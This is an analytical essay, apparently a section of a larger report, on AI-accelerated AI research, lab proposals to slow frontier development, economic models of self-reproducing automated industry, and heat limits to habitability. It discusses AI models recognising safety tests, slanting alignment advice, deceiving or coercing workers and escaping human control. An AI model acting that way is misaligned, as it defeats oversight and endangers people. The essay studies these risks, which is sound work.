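If coding takes half of a project's time, making it eight times faster speeds up the project by a factor of 1.8. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed, because the rest of the work would take as long as before.

METR's estimates give a similar number. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. The close match is luck, since both of the figures I chose are rough and uncertain. But it shows that faster coding could have produced a doubling without AI easing any of the bottlenecks Selsam lists. In that case the speed-up would soon level off unless AI also got better at the rest of the job.

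TasteVal offers some evidence that it might. In September Selsam saw no clear trend to extrapolate in experiment design. A month later Jaffe and Sherburn reported that models' efficiency at designing experiments had doubled about every three months since December 2025. More efficient experiments would also reduce the waiting, because a lab that learns more from each run needs fewer runs. But TasteVal has only eight tasks, and the models' overstated write-ups in Epoch AI's test suggest that they are still weak at interpreting results.

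Nobody seems to have measured how well models decide what to scale up and when. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. It has little confidence in that finding because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles.

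The measurements fit Selsam's modest version of the feedback loop fairly well. People still direct the research, AI mostly assists, and each better model appears to help somewhat with the next. The measurements also share the weakness he admits in benchmarks. The doubling METR found applies to well-specified tasks, and overpowering humanity is very far from a well-specified task.

Even if we knew the exact rate of progress, we couldn't date his scenario, because nobody knows how far today's models are from that ability. If the distance were, for illustration, ten years of progress at the rate of 2024 and 2025, it would take 7.7 years at 1.3 times that rate, five years at twice the rate, and 3.3 years at three times the rate. If the rate started at double and kept doubling every year, it would take a little over two years. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement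 less than a year away, which assumes that the remaining bottlenecks are resolved on schedule.

### What the companies have proposed and done

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down in his essay of 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. (He called the July agents a "fanatically devoted collective", which is a stronger description than their recorded motives support.)

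Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier lab would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" for alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability. His proposal did not include a halt to training.

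Altman and Musk supported the call, but neither endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Sam Altman Warns AI Could 'Lose Control' or Concentrate Power*, Altman called on 14 September for federal safety requirements and said that OpenAI writes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, before running frontier reinforcement learning (training by reward).

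OpenAI had already slowed down once, in August, when it delayed GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face led the company to pause parts of its frontier development. The interruption was short, since Astra came out on 3 September.

Both companies have since given independent evaluators access. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research and two organizations that study the insides of models, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

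On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit the models to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. A regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous in testing, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A speed limit, meant to keep AI from fully taking over its own development, would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable AI. The last principle is a slower pace at the frontier in general.

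Anthropic also took steps on its own. It delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security. It moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, with more than a hundred other employees to follow, and put sensitive training on isolated clusters. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Hours after the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

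### How much time these measures gain

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, and the improvements they yield can go into the postponed run. Amodei expects this to make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it. He and the forecasters could both be right, because the forecasters estimated the delay to the first dangerous model at any company, not to Anthropic's next model.

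A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of AI takeoff. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day version delayed it by 37. They explain that the delays are short because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

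The time lost in one generation is therefore roughly

length of the wait × (1 − research speed with the old model ÷ research speed with the new model)

If a new model makes research only a tenth faster, a 60-day wait delays research by five to six days. If it doubles the speed, the delay is 30 days, and four such generations would add up to about four months. A waiting rule slows research most when the feedback loop is strongest, which fits Amodei's description of it as a control rod. But even the 60-day version gains only about four months, while he hopes for one or two years. Any errors in the takeoff model also affect these results, so they don't independently confirm the forecasters' low opinion of the training delay.

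Others doubt that anyone could tell whether Anthropic keeps its word. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date for the training run. The company had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October, before it went public, and it kept releasing products during the autumn. Embedded evaluators could check the dates in future if Anthropic lets them publish their findings.

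Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that the offer is too small. He assumes, optimistically by his own account, that Claude would take six more generations to get from the start of full self-improvement to a dangerous level of capability. Six 14-day waits would then add only twelve weeks, even if research stopped completely during each one.

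### Whether slowing down meets Selsam's objection

Selsam's complaint about pacing concerns whether safety tests are informative more than how much time labs have to run them. If the tests stop being informative, a lab could spend an extra year carefully running thousands of them and learn nothing new. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when it is built badly. The two views are more compatible than they seem, because researchers can learn a lot from a model about training, security and how its network works while learning little about what it would do with unchecked power.

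If tests become less informative as models become more capable, that is also a reason to slow down early. In the earlier calculation, a run of clean results was strong evidence of alignment if a misaligned model would recognize half the tests, but weak evidence if it would recognize nearly all of them. A year spent with models at the present level could therefore produce far more usable evidence than a year spent with their successors. Selsam's objection is strongest against a slowdown in which models pass through the stage where tests are informative a little later, and developers then rely on tests just as heavily.

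The proposals differ in how much they rely on such tests. Testing and auditing rely on them most. An auditor can measure whether a model is able to help design a pathogen, and Selsam himself trusts measurements of ability, but certifying the model's motives is harder. A safety case is also only as accurate as its evidence, but it has the advantage that the developer must make it before training goes ahead. If good behavior no longer counts for much as evidence, an honest safety case should fail, and the training should not happen. That would meet Selsam's objection, provided that someone other than the developer judges the case.

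Embedded evaluators can get around part of the problem. They can read records of models doing real work inside the company, where awareness of being tested is rarer, and examine how a model was trained. They could also check that developers are not training models against the measurements of internal activity meant to reveal bad intentions. Access helped METR find that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration. But evaluators see models only while people are still in control, so they cannot observe the situation that worries Selsam either.

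Speed limits don't depend on judging a model's motives. Their weakness is that Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts work on alignment, security and safety. A new model can advise on alignment from its first day, and Selsam fears models may slant that advice. Extending the wait to alignment research would remove that risk for two weeks, but it would also keep the best available tool from alignment researchers, who most want the extra time.

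OpenAI's proposed limit on superintelligence comes closest to what Selsam seems to want, which is for AI systems never to become powerful enough to overrule people. Enforcing it would require measuring the systems' abilities rather than their alignment. Its effectiveness would depend on where the limit is set and who can change it, and calling it "flexible" raises doubts about both.

Lifland also thinks pacing is not enough, for a different reason. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If talks failed because China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race.

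### The case against slowing

Amodei himself emphasizes the harm delay could do. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, each year of delay means more deaths, and someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely could reasonably oppose slowing down. Critics of doomsaying in Breakthrough Journal argue more mildly that, in their experience, new technological risks usually turn out to resemble old ones and can be handled with less sweeping measures.

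The US government has refused to slow AI development, mainly because of competition with China. President Trump responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, also disagreed with the call to slow down.

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training, and to have an outside auditor or evaluator check that their controls work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor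 or set a single testing method. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord thus supports something like Amodei's first step but doesn't limit the speed of AI development.

China also rejected the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The state-run newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei's essays partly support that reading, because he wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls in place, and he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Even so, the two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed the agreement.

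ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* challenges the usual argument that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will carry on at the same speed and overtake them. Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that others have already proved, which saves computing power. They would lose some of that help if American labs slowed down. The essay estimates that Chinese labs are about 6 to 7 months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans.

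For example, if American labs kept their new models from the public for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have to wait six months longer to learn from them. The true gap might then stay the same or even widen. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China.

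That conclusion holds for a slowdown of some months, but Lifland wants one of many years, and a lead of 6 or even 14 months could not cover that. Selsam goes further and wants AI systems never to gain the power to act unconstrained by people. Under that aim, even with a lead over China, both countries would still eventually have to agree not to build such systems.

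## Economic models of how fast automated industry could grow

Selsam did not estimate how fast runaway industrialization would proceed, but several economists and forecasters have tried to. They use the term "industrial explosion" for very fast growth that begins once machines build the machines that do physical work. Most of them assume that people still own and direct the economy. Their calculations are still relevant to Selsam's scenario because, regardless of who is in control, the time a set of factories needs to build a copy of itself depends mainly on steel, power and construction.

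### Why the supply of workers limits growth now

A factory today needs workers, and no industry can manufacture those. If a country doubles its machines while its workforce stays the same, many of the new machines will stand idle or add little. Economists often approximate this as

output = machines^α × workers^(1 − α)

where α is the share of all earnings that goes to the owners of capital (machines, buildings and the like). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts that share at around a quarter. Doubling the machines alone then raises output by only 19 percent. Sooner or later, another machine costs more than it brings in.

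Robots that could do every job would count as workers in this formula. An economy could then double its output by doubling its machines and workers together, and could repeat this as often as materials and energy allowed. Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed the theory in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and concluded that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone, so faster AI research of the kind METR measured at Anthropic does not guarantee an industrial explosion.

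How fast automated industry could grow depends heavily on whether it is fully automated. The economists Jones and Tonetti found that handing a task over to machines doesn't raise productivity at the moment of the switch. Productivity rises afterwards because machines improve faster than people do, by at least 3 percentage points a year across the sectors studied. Industry has automated tasks this way for generations without explosive growth, because people still had to do the rest.

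Once people are no longer needed, a very simple model describes how capital reproduces itself:

growth rate = share reinvested × yearly output per unit of capital − depreciation

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ growth rate

Depreciation is the fraction of the capital that wears out each year, and ln 2 is about 0.69.

### A doubling about once a year

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, has made the most detailed estimate. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) assumes an AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost, and argues that it could also operate robots. He assumes no other new technology. He finds that a fully automated economy using American production methods from 2017 could double its output roughly every year.

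His data come from input-output tables, the US government's record of what each industry buys from every other. For about 400 industries, he adds how much equipment each one holds and how fast it wears out. On a path of steady growth, all output has to go somewhere:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry. For each dollar of an industry's output, A gives the materials and services it uses up, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the equipment it must own. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest growth rate g that such an economy can sustain and the mix of industries that achieves it.

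Binder's series of technical posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives a maximum of 0.61 a year if labor is free and factories keep their present hours. He solves for all the industries at once, so his method has no single figure for output per unit of capital, but his results imply one. Equipment wears out at 10 to 20 percent a year and structures at 2 to 4 percent. The fastest-growing economy would hold roughly equal amounts of each, which makes average depreciation about 9 percent. If the economy reinvests everything, the simple model needs a yearly output of about 0.70 per unit of capital to match Binder's rate:

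1.00 × 0.70 − 0.09 = 0.61 a year

0.69 ÷ 0.61 = 1.1 years

A dollar's worth of factories and machines would produce about 70 cents' worth of new ones in a year, and 9 cents' worth would replace what wore out.

| Share of output reinvested | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 0.26 | 2.7 years |
| 20% | 0.05 | 14 years |
| 13% | about 0 | none |

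Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, which corresponds to the third row. So most of the difference between ordinary growth and an explosion comes from reinvesting more, and the machines need not be any better. Binder says building many more factories is pointless today because nobody would staff them.

He gives a doubling time of 20 months, rather than 2.7 years, for an economy that reinvests half its output. His method yields about 20 months if factories run around the clock and half of the output left after replacing worn-out machines goes into growth.

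Binder expects robots and computer chips to be cheap compared with wages. A $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labor around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. He writes in the essay that even a tenfold increase in these costs would not significantly affect growth, but in his technical tables an increase of that size lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1.

The technical series adds the obstacles one at a time, so each row below includes the obstacles from the rows above it. The figures are doubling times in years.

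| Added to the model | Factories keep present hours | Factories run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and chips | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Consumption slows growth more than any physical obstacle in the table. When one reader of the series asked who would buy a car every other day, another compared this to someone building automated factories on an alien planet, where growth wouldn't depend on whether the native animals wanted the products. The comparison describes Selsam's scenario well, because an AI that wanted more industry for its own purposes could reinvest nearly everything, which would put it near the fourth row. It is weak for an economy that serves people, unless governments or companies race one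 another.

Binder repeated the calculation for 18 wealthy countries with coarser data. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose figures he distrusts, the doubling times range from 1.0 year in France and Finland to 1.8 years in Germany, so the result is not specific to American data. The calculation assumes that industries would keep using the same mix of inputs even as their sizes changed enormously, with machinery growing from 1.1 percent of the economy to 17 percent. Binder warns against taking those shares too literally.

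### Ore, oil and electricity

Mining could limit growth because, as miners use up the best deposits, they have to process more rock for each ton of metal. Copper ore averaged about 2 percent copper in 1900 and averages about 0.5 percent today. Binder estimates that if the economy grew tenfold, miners would be working ore with about 0.15 percent copper and would need about 3.3 times as much capital per ton. Below roughly 0.1 percent, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock minerals, and the energy needed to extract them may jump a hundredfold or more.

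Binder replies that mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its cost barely slow overall growth. Aluminum, which is abundant, can also replace copper in most wiring and motors. This seems convincing for the first few doublings. The estimates become much less reliable as copper nears the threshold, where Binder says his smooth extrapolation probably breaks down.

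Oil is a harder limit. Building enough capital for an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust the reserves. Coal would last far longer, but Binder considers burning it on that scale catastrophic for the climate. An AI with no interest in the climate might burn it anyway. Even at the costs Binder projects for 2030, switching everything to solar power with batteries would lengthen the doubling time from about 0.9 years to 1.5, and switching to nuclear power would lengthen it to 1.4. The solar figure assumes four hours of battery storage. A reader objected that this is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, adding that batteries can be expensive.

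### The time it takes to build

Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. During construction, materials are tied up and produce nothing. The cost of waiting grows with the speed of everything else, as another simple formula from the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows. If a unit of capital produces a units of new capital a year, and each takes L years to come into use, then, leaving out wear,

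g = a × e^(−gL)

When *a* is 0.70, a six-month delay lengthens the doubling time from 12 months to about 16. When *a* is 2, the same delay lengthens it from about 4 months to 7. If a robot economy were much more productive than today's economy, its growth would therefore speed up by a smaller factor than its productivity, unless it could also build faster.

Binder's projections of faster growth are less certain than his projection that industry doubles yearly. He gets doubling times of four to eight months by assuming that industry drops offices and other things only human workers need, uses cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and revives older production methods. The older methods help because factories in 1947 used more workers and fewer machines for each ton of steel, which would make sense again if robot labor were cheap. He calls these adjustments a grab bag with many uncertainties,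 and they also assume that AI removes all regulatory delay.

Today's economy would also need time to change what it produces. It supplies plenty of consumer goods and services but few machine tools and hardly any autonomous robots. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this change industry by industry while holding people's consumption at its present level. If plants keep their present hours, energy output, which Binder considers the best measure of the economy's overall size, takes about four years to double and about two more to double again. The figures are similar if plants run around the clock with a half-year construction delay and a savings rate of 50 percent.

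These four years begin only when AI can do all the work. But an industry that reproduces itself can start small without losing much time. In a simplified version of the model, investors who put 13 percent of US output each year into a fully automated sector would double total output in about five years. If they put in 0.1 percent, now about $34 billion a year, doubling would take about twelve years. A swarm of AI agents controlling only a few companies would be only years slower than a whole country. It would still need people to sell it materials and not interfere in the meantime.

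### Supply chains, stubborn tasks and permits

Averages across an industry can hide a bottleneck in one product. A reader of the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested advanced computer chips as an example, because their supply chain is very complex and has long waits for equipment. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that producers could compensate for long lead times by expanding the industry. He conceded that he had not investigated chips in detail and that a larger sector in his data might conceal a shortage. An input that accounts for a small share of spending can still be hard to expand, so the objection remains unresolved until someone models it.

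Some tasks might also be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. He expects that AI would by then have found a way to automate the remaining tasks. If people must do a fraction h of the work, output can grow to 1/h times its present level. That allows a little over four doublings if they must do one task in 20, and a little over two if they must do one in five.

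This reply is weaker in Selsam's scenario than in Binder's because it depends on workers willingly moving to the remaining tasks. People who had just lost control of their machines might refuse to repair the ones that build more machines. An AI would have to automate those tasks before it stopped cooperating with people, deceive people about what they were working on, or coerce them.

Permits and local opposition can delay construction that is otherwise ready to start. Contrary Research's *Mapping the Shadow Grid*, an investment firm's report on power for data centers, describes waits of up to seven years for a grid connection in major US markets. It also describes 56 gigawatts of announced private power plants that bypass the grid. Binder similarly argues that if one state forbids the robots, the investment moves next door, and if one country does, another gains the larger industrial base.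 He thinks regulation will slow an industrial explosion, but that stopping it everywhere would be very hard. Regulation would not slow an AI that people could no longer restrain, because it could build without permits.

### Forethought's three stages

A year before Binder's essay, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar described how an industrial explosion might speed up over time. Their self-described rough research note for Forethought, *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), divides the process into human labor directed by AI, robot factories that run themselves, and manufacturing on a very small scale.

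In the first stage, AI systems watch workers through cameras and microphones, advise them from moment to moment, and reorganize whole factories. Forethought estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold. Getting individual workers closer to the level of the best ones would double output, running firms as well as the top firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. Multiplied together, these gains come to a factor of 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10.

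This is probably the weakest of the numbers. The factors may overlap, because the best-run firms presumably employ many of the best workers. More workers and better advice also don't add machines. Binder's figures imply that running every American plant every hour of the week would only about double what the existing equipment can make. He also estimates a much smaller gain from good management. The best tenth of plants produce at least about 50 percent more than average from the same inputs, and he expects AI to close only a third of that gap. A tenfold rise would therefore require a lot of new equipment, which would take time to build.

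Forethought expects the number of robots to double in about a year at first, and reaches this figure in two ways. The first starts from US manufacturing, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it takes about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth. Running the machines day and night and managing them better might cut that to a year or less. The second starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years because building factories quickly is expensive, then shortens it to about a year because AI would replace the costly human planning that goes into making robots.

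The agreement between Forethought's and Binder's estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because they share a method. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison of output with capital. Forethought is also more cautious at the end of its appendix than in its main text, and expects the initial doubling time to be on the order of "a few years, rather than months or decades". Both sources seem to support early doubling times of between one and four years, provided that AI really can do all the work.

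Robot production should then speed up as manufacturers learn from experience. Using cost records from other industries, Forethought estimates that the robot stock would have to double between one and five times before robots cost half as much and the growth rate doubled. If that takes three doublings each time, and the first takes a year, the total time is

3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 6 years

for an endless series of doublings. Nothing physical can double endlessly, so something has to run out within those six years or the learning has to slow down. Reaching a doubling time of under a week would take 18 doublings at this rate, which means about 260,000 times as many robots.

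The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build other things. Forethought puts the fastest possible doubling time at days or weeks, based on living things. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but they don't show that anything so fast could also build a power station. An engineer who commented on Binder's series estimated about five weeks for a machine shop shrunk to a fifth of normal size, on the grounds that most industrial processes run faster when everything is smaller. (Ovens and electric motors, he noted, do not.)

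Forethought also checked whether the number of robots could come to double that fast before the planet ran out of energy for them. Its calculation starts with fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots and ends with a billion times as many, the number that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power. That allows enough doublings for learning to shorten the doubling time to days or even hours. But at the 100 watts per robot that Forethought assumes, 100,000 robots would draw only 10 megawatts, a hundredth of what one large AI campus uses. Industry as a whole starts far closer to the energy limit, so it has far fewer doublings left to learn from. Forethought acknowledges that factories and other equipment might improve more slowly than robots and hold them back. The estimate of days or weeks is best read as a guess about what physics permits, and it provides very little evidence about what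 would happen.

### Economists who expect much less

Most economists forecast much slower growth. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 1 percent to US GDP, the value of everything the country produces, over ten years. Binder objects that this estimate in effect assumes AI will keep its 2023 abilities for a decade. He argues that anyone who forecasts slow growth is implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, which "may be right" but is a claim about technology, not economics.

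A more theoretical objection is that the returns from adding machines would fall. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht points to the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace workers with machines when prices change. Most estimates are well below one. If the elasticity is below one and the workforce is fixed, adding more machines would eventually increase output by almost nothing. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel reply that AI changes this by making workers much easier to replace. They are right about machines that can do everything a worker does, because such machines add to the workforce. But the existing estimates are based on machines that can't, and they remain the better guide until more capable ones exist.

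The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that AI will transform science and technology, but that growth will be orders of magnitude lower than the explosive forecasts. It criticizes the forecasts' dependence on endogenous growth theory, in which a larger economy finances more research and the research makes the economy larger. That objection matters for models like the one in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026). In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere leads to unlimited growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough, but the critics dispute how fast it will spread.

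Binder's calculation of a yearly doubling avoids the dispute about research because he assumes no new ideas. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed him about it in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview on a discussion forum, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little information about how likely it is. That seems right, because Binder calculates a maximum growth rate, and economies rarely grow at their maximum.

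### Robots and data centers today

Factories worldwide had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 percent more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 new ones, 59 percent of them in China. The simple growth model fits these numbers. New robots equaled about 13 percent of the existing stock and about 4 percent went out of service, so the stock grew 9 percent, a rate that would double it in eight years.

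The federation expects growth in installations to slow from 11 percent in 2025 to 9 percent in 2026, and then to an average of about 7 percent a year until 2029. In Binder's model, by contrast, automated industry would build tens of millions of robots within a few years of full automation.

Data centers are growing much faster. Americans now spend about $840 billion a year on them and the equipment inside, or 2.5 percent of GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that the country will complete 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032, at about $41 billion per gigawatt. Relative to the economy, that would be a bigger investment boom than the railroads. The new data centers would add roughly as much electricity demand as all American homes have today, which is a little over a third of the national total. That increase would take about seven years, while Binder's automated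 economy would double total demand in four.

The AI boom has had a small effect on the US economy so far. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that building data centers has raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent. Spending had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but he assumes that three-quarters of the increase went to imports, which add to other countries' production. Including the stock market boom that came with the construction raises his estimate to about 0.6 percent.

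This estimate is much lower than a figure from Furman that circulated widely a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reported his finding that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025. The two are compatible because the 92 percent was a share of recorded growth, while his new estimate compares the economy with what it would have been without the boom. Furman said at the time of the earlier figure that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would probably have helped other sectors grow.

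GDP is also an imperfect measure of an industrial explosion. If machines made goods extremely cheap, physical output could grow far more than its dollar value, so Binder counts physical production instead. Epoch AI found that official statistics already understate US GDP growth in the present boom by about 0.3 percentage points because they omit most of the income that the chip company Nvidia generates in the country.

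Furman's 0.3 percent also excludes anything AI itself contributes to production. He sees signs of such a contribution but calls them "debatable and not large". In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) likewise find only small effects on productivity. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and prices of data center inputs such as memory chips have risen. Binder's model predicts rising prices at the start of an industrial boom, but any sudden increase in demand would also cause them.

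| | Binder's automated economy | Measured or projected now |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the robot stock | about 1 year | about 8 years |
| US electricity use | doubles in about 4 years | up by a good third by 2032 |
| Share of US output reinvested | up to 100% | about 20% |
| US factory construction | rises steeply | fell 22% in a year |

The last row is the most informative. Furman found that American construction of factories, offices and warehouses is shrinking while data centers multiply. A self-reproducing economy would do nearly the reverse. In Binder's fastest-growing mix, construction and machinery make up more than a third of output, and data centers half a percent. Data centers produce computation but cannot make steel, chips or more data centers, and people still have to do much of the work at every step between the mine and the finished building.

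Self-reproducing industry does not exist today, and neither robot sales nor data-center construction shows that it has begun. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current AI systems were not close to the kind his calculation requires, and that his attempts to automate his own job had failed. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* proposes a more direct sign than GDP. The measure is how much of each dollar spent on a product ultimately pays for capital, and how much for labor, across the whole supply chain. For a robot made entirely by other machines, from mining the ore onward, labor's share would be zero.

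## How much industry it would take to make the Earth uninhabitable

Damon Binder's estimate allows for automated industry to double about once a year. If it kept doubling at that rate, it would reach physical limits within about a decade. *Personal Statement on AI Risk* names no physical mechanism, so the ones below are candidates, not Selsam's predictions. The most general is waste heat, which no factory can avoid producing because all the energy it uses eventually turns into heat. Carbon dioxide, the loss of farmland, water shortages and poisoning could also make the Earth uninhabitable, some of them earlier.

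### How much heat people can survive

People need breathable air, water, food, and surroundings cool enough for the body to shed heat. In air hotter than the skin, sweating is the only way to lose heat, and sweat evaporates slowly when the air is humid. Physiologists therefore use the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature to which evaporation can cool the air. Skin is about 35°C, so at a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C even a resting person in the shade can't shed heat. In 2010 Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber proposed six hours in such conditions as the limit of survival.

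Experiments put the limit lower. Meade, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*, first estimated the wet-bulb temperature at which each of 12 volunteers began to overheat, about 32.3°C. Each volunteer then spent up to nine hours slightly above that point, at about 33.7°C, and up to nine hours slightly below it, at 30.9°C. In the hotter sessions, body temperature rose continuously and would have reached heat stroke level within ten hours. In the cooler sessions it also rose, but so slowly that heat stroke would have taken more than a day. The hotter sessions were at 42°C and 57 percent humidity, and many volunteers couldn't finish them, according to Rizk's *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance*.

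No single temperature separates safe heat from deadly heat. *Why not 35 C* describes experiments in which even young, healthy people began to overheat at a wet-bulb temperature of about 30.6°C in warm, humid air, but three of the four models that *HomoTherm* compares allow survival above 37°C. People can stand much higher temperatures in dry air. In *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity*, Xu, Rioux and colleagues (2024) calculated that someone barely moving could last six hours without dangerous strain at 50°C if humidity was 5 percent, but only at 34°C if it was 95 percent.

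Heatwaves kill well below all these limits, because their victims are often old, ill or working. None of the deadly heatwaves catalogued in *Reclassifying lethal heat* passed a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, and more than half stayed below 25°C. But people already use technology to live in places that would otherwise be too harsh, as *Simplicity lacks robustness when projecting heat-health outcomes in a changing climate* points out.

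Sherwood and Huber estimated that the world would have to warm by 5 to 7°C before some places passed a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C every year. According to *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat*, later climate models produced such heat around the Persian Gulf and in South Asia after 3 to 4°C of warming, though not every year. With 12°C of warming, large parts of the Earth could become uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. Food supplies might fail with less warming. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, cite models in which a rapid rise of about 6°C causes biodiversity to collapse worldwide, because species that could stand the heat depend on others that can't.

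A rise of 10°C is therefore a reasonable benchmark for making the Earth inhospitable to most of the people now living on it. Some people could still survive near the poles, or in cooled buildings for as long as they had power and food.

### The waste-heat calculation

People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. Spread over the whole surface of the Earth, that is

20 × 10^12 watts ÷ 5.1 × 10^14 square meters = 0.04 watts per square meter

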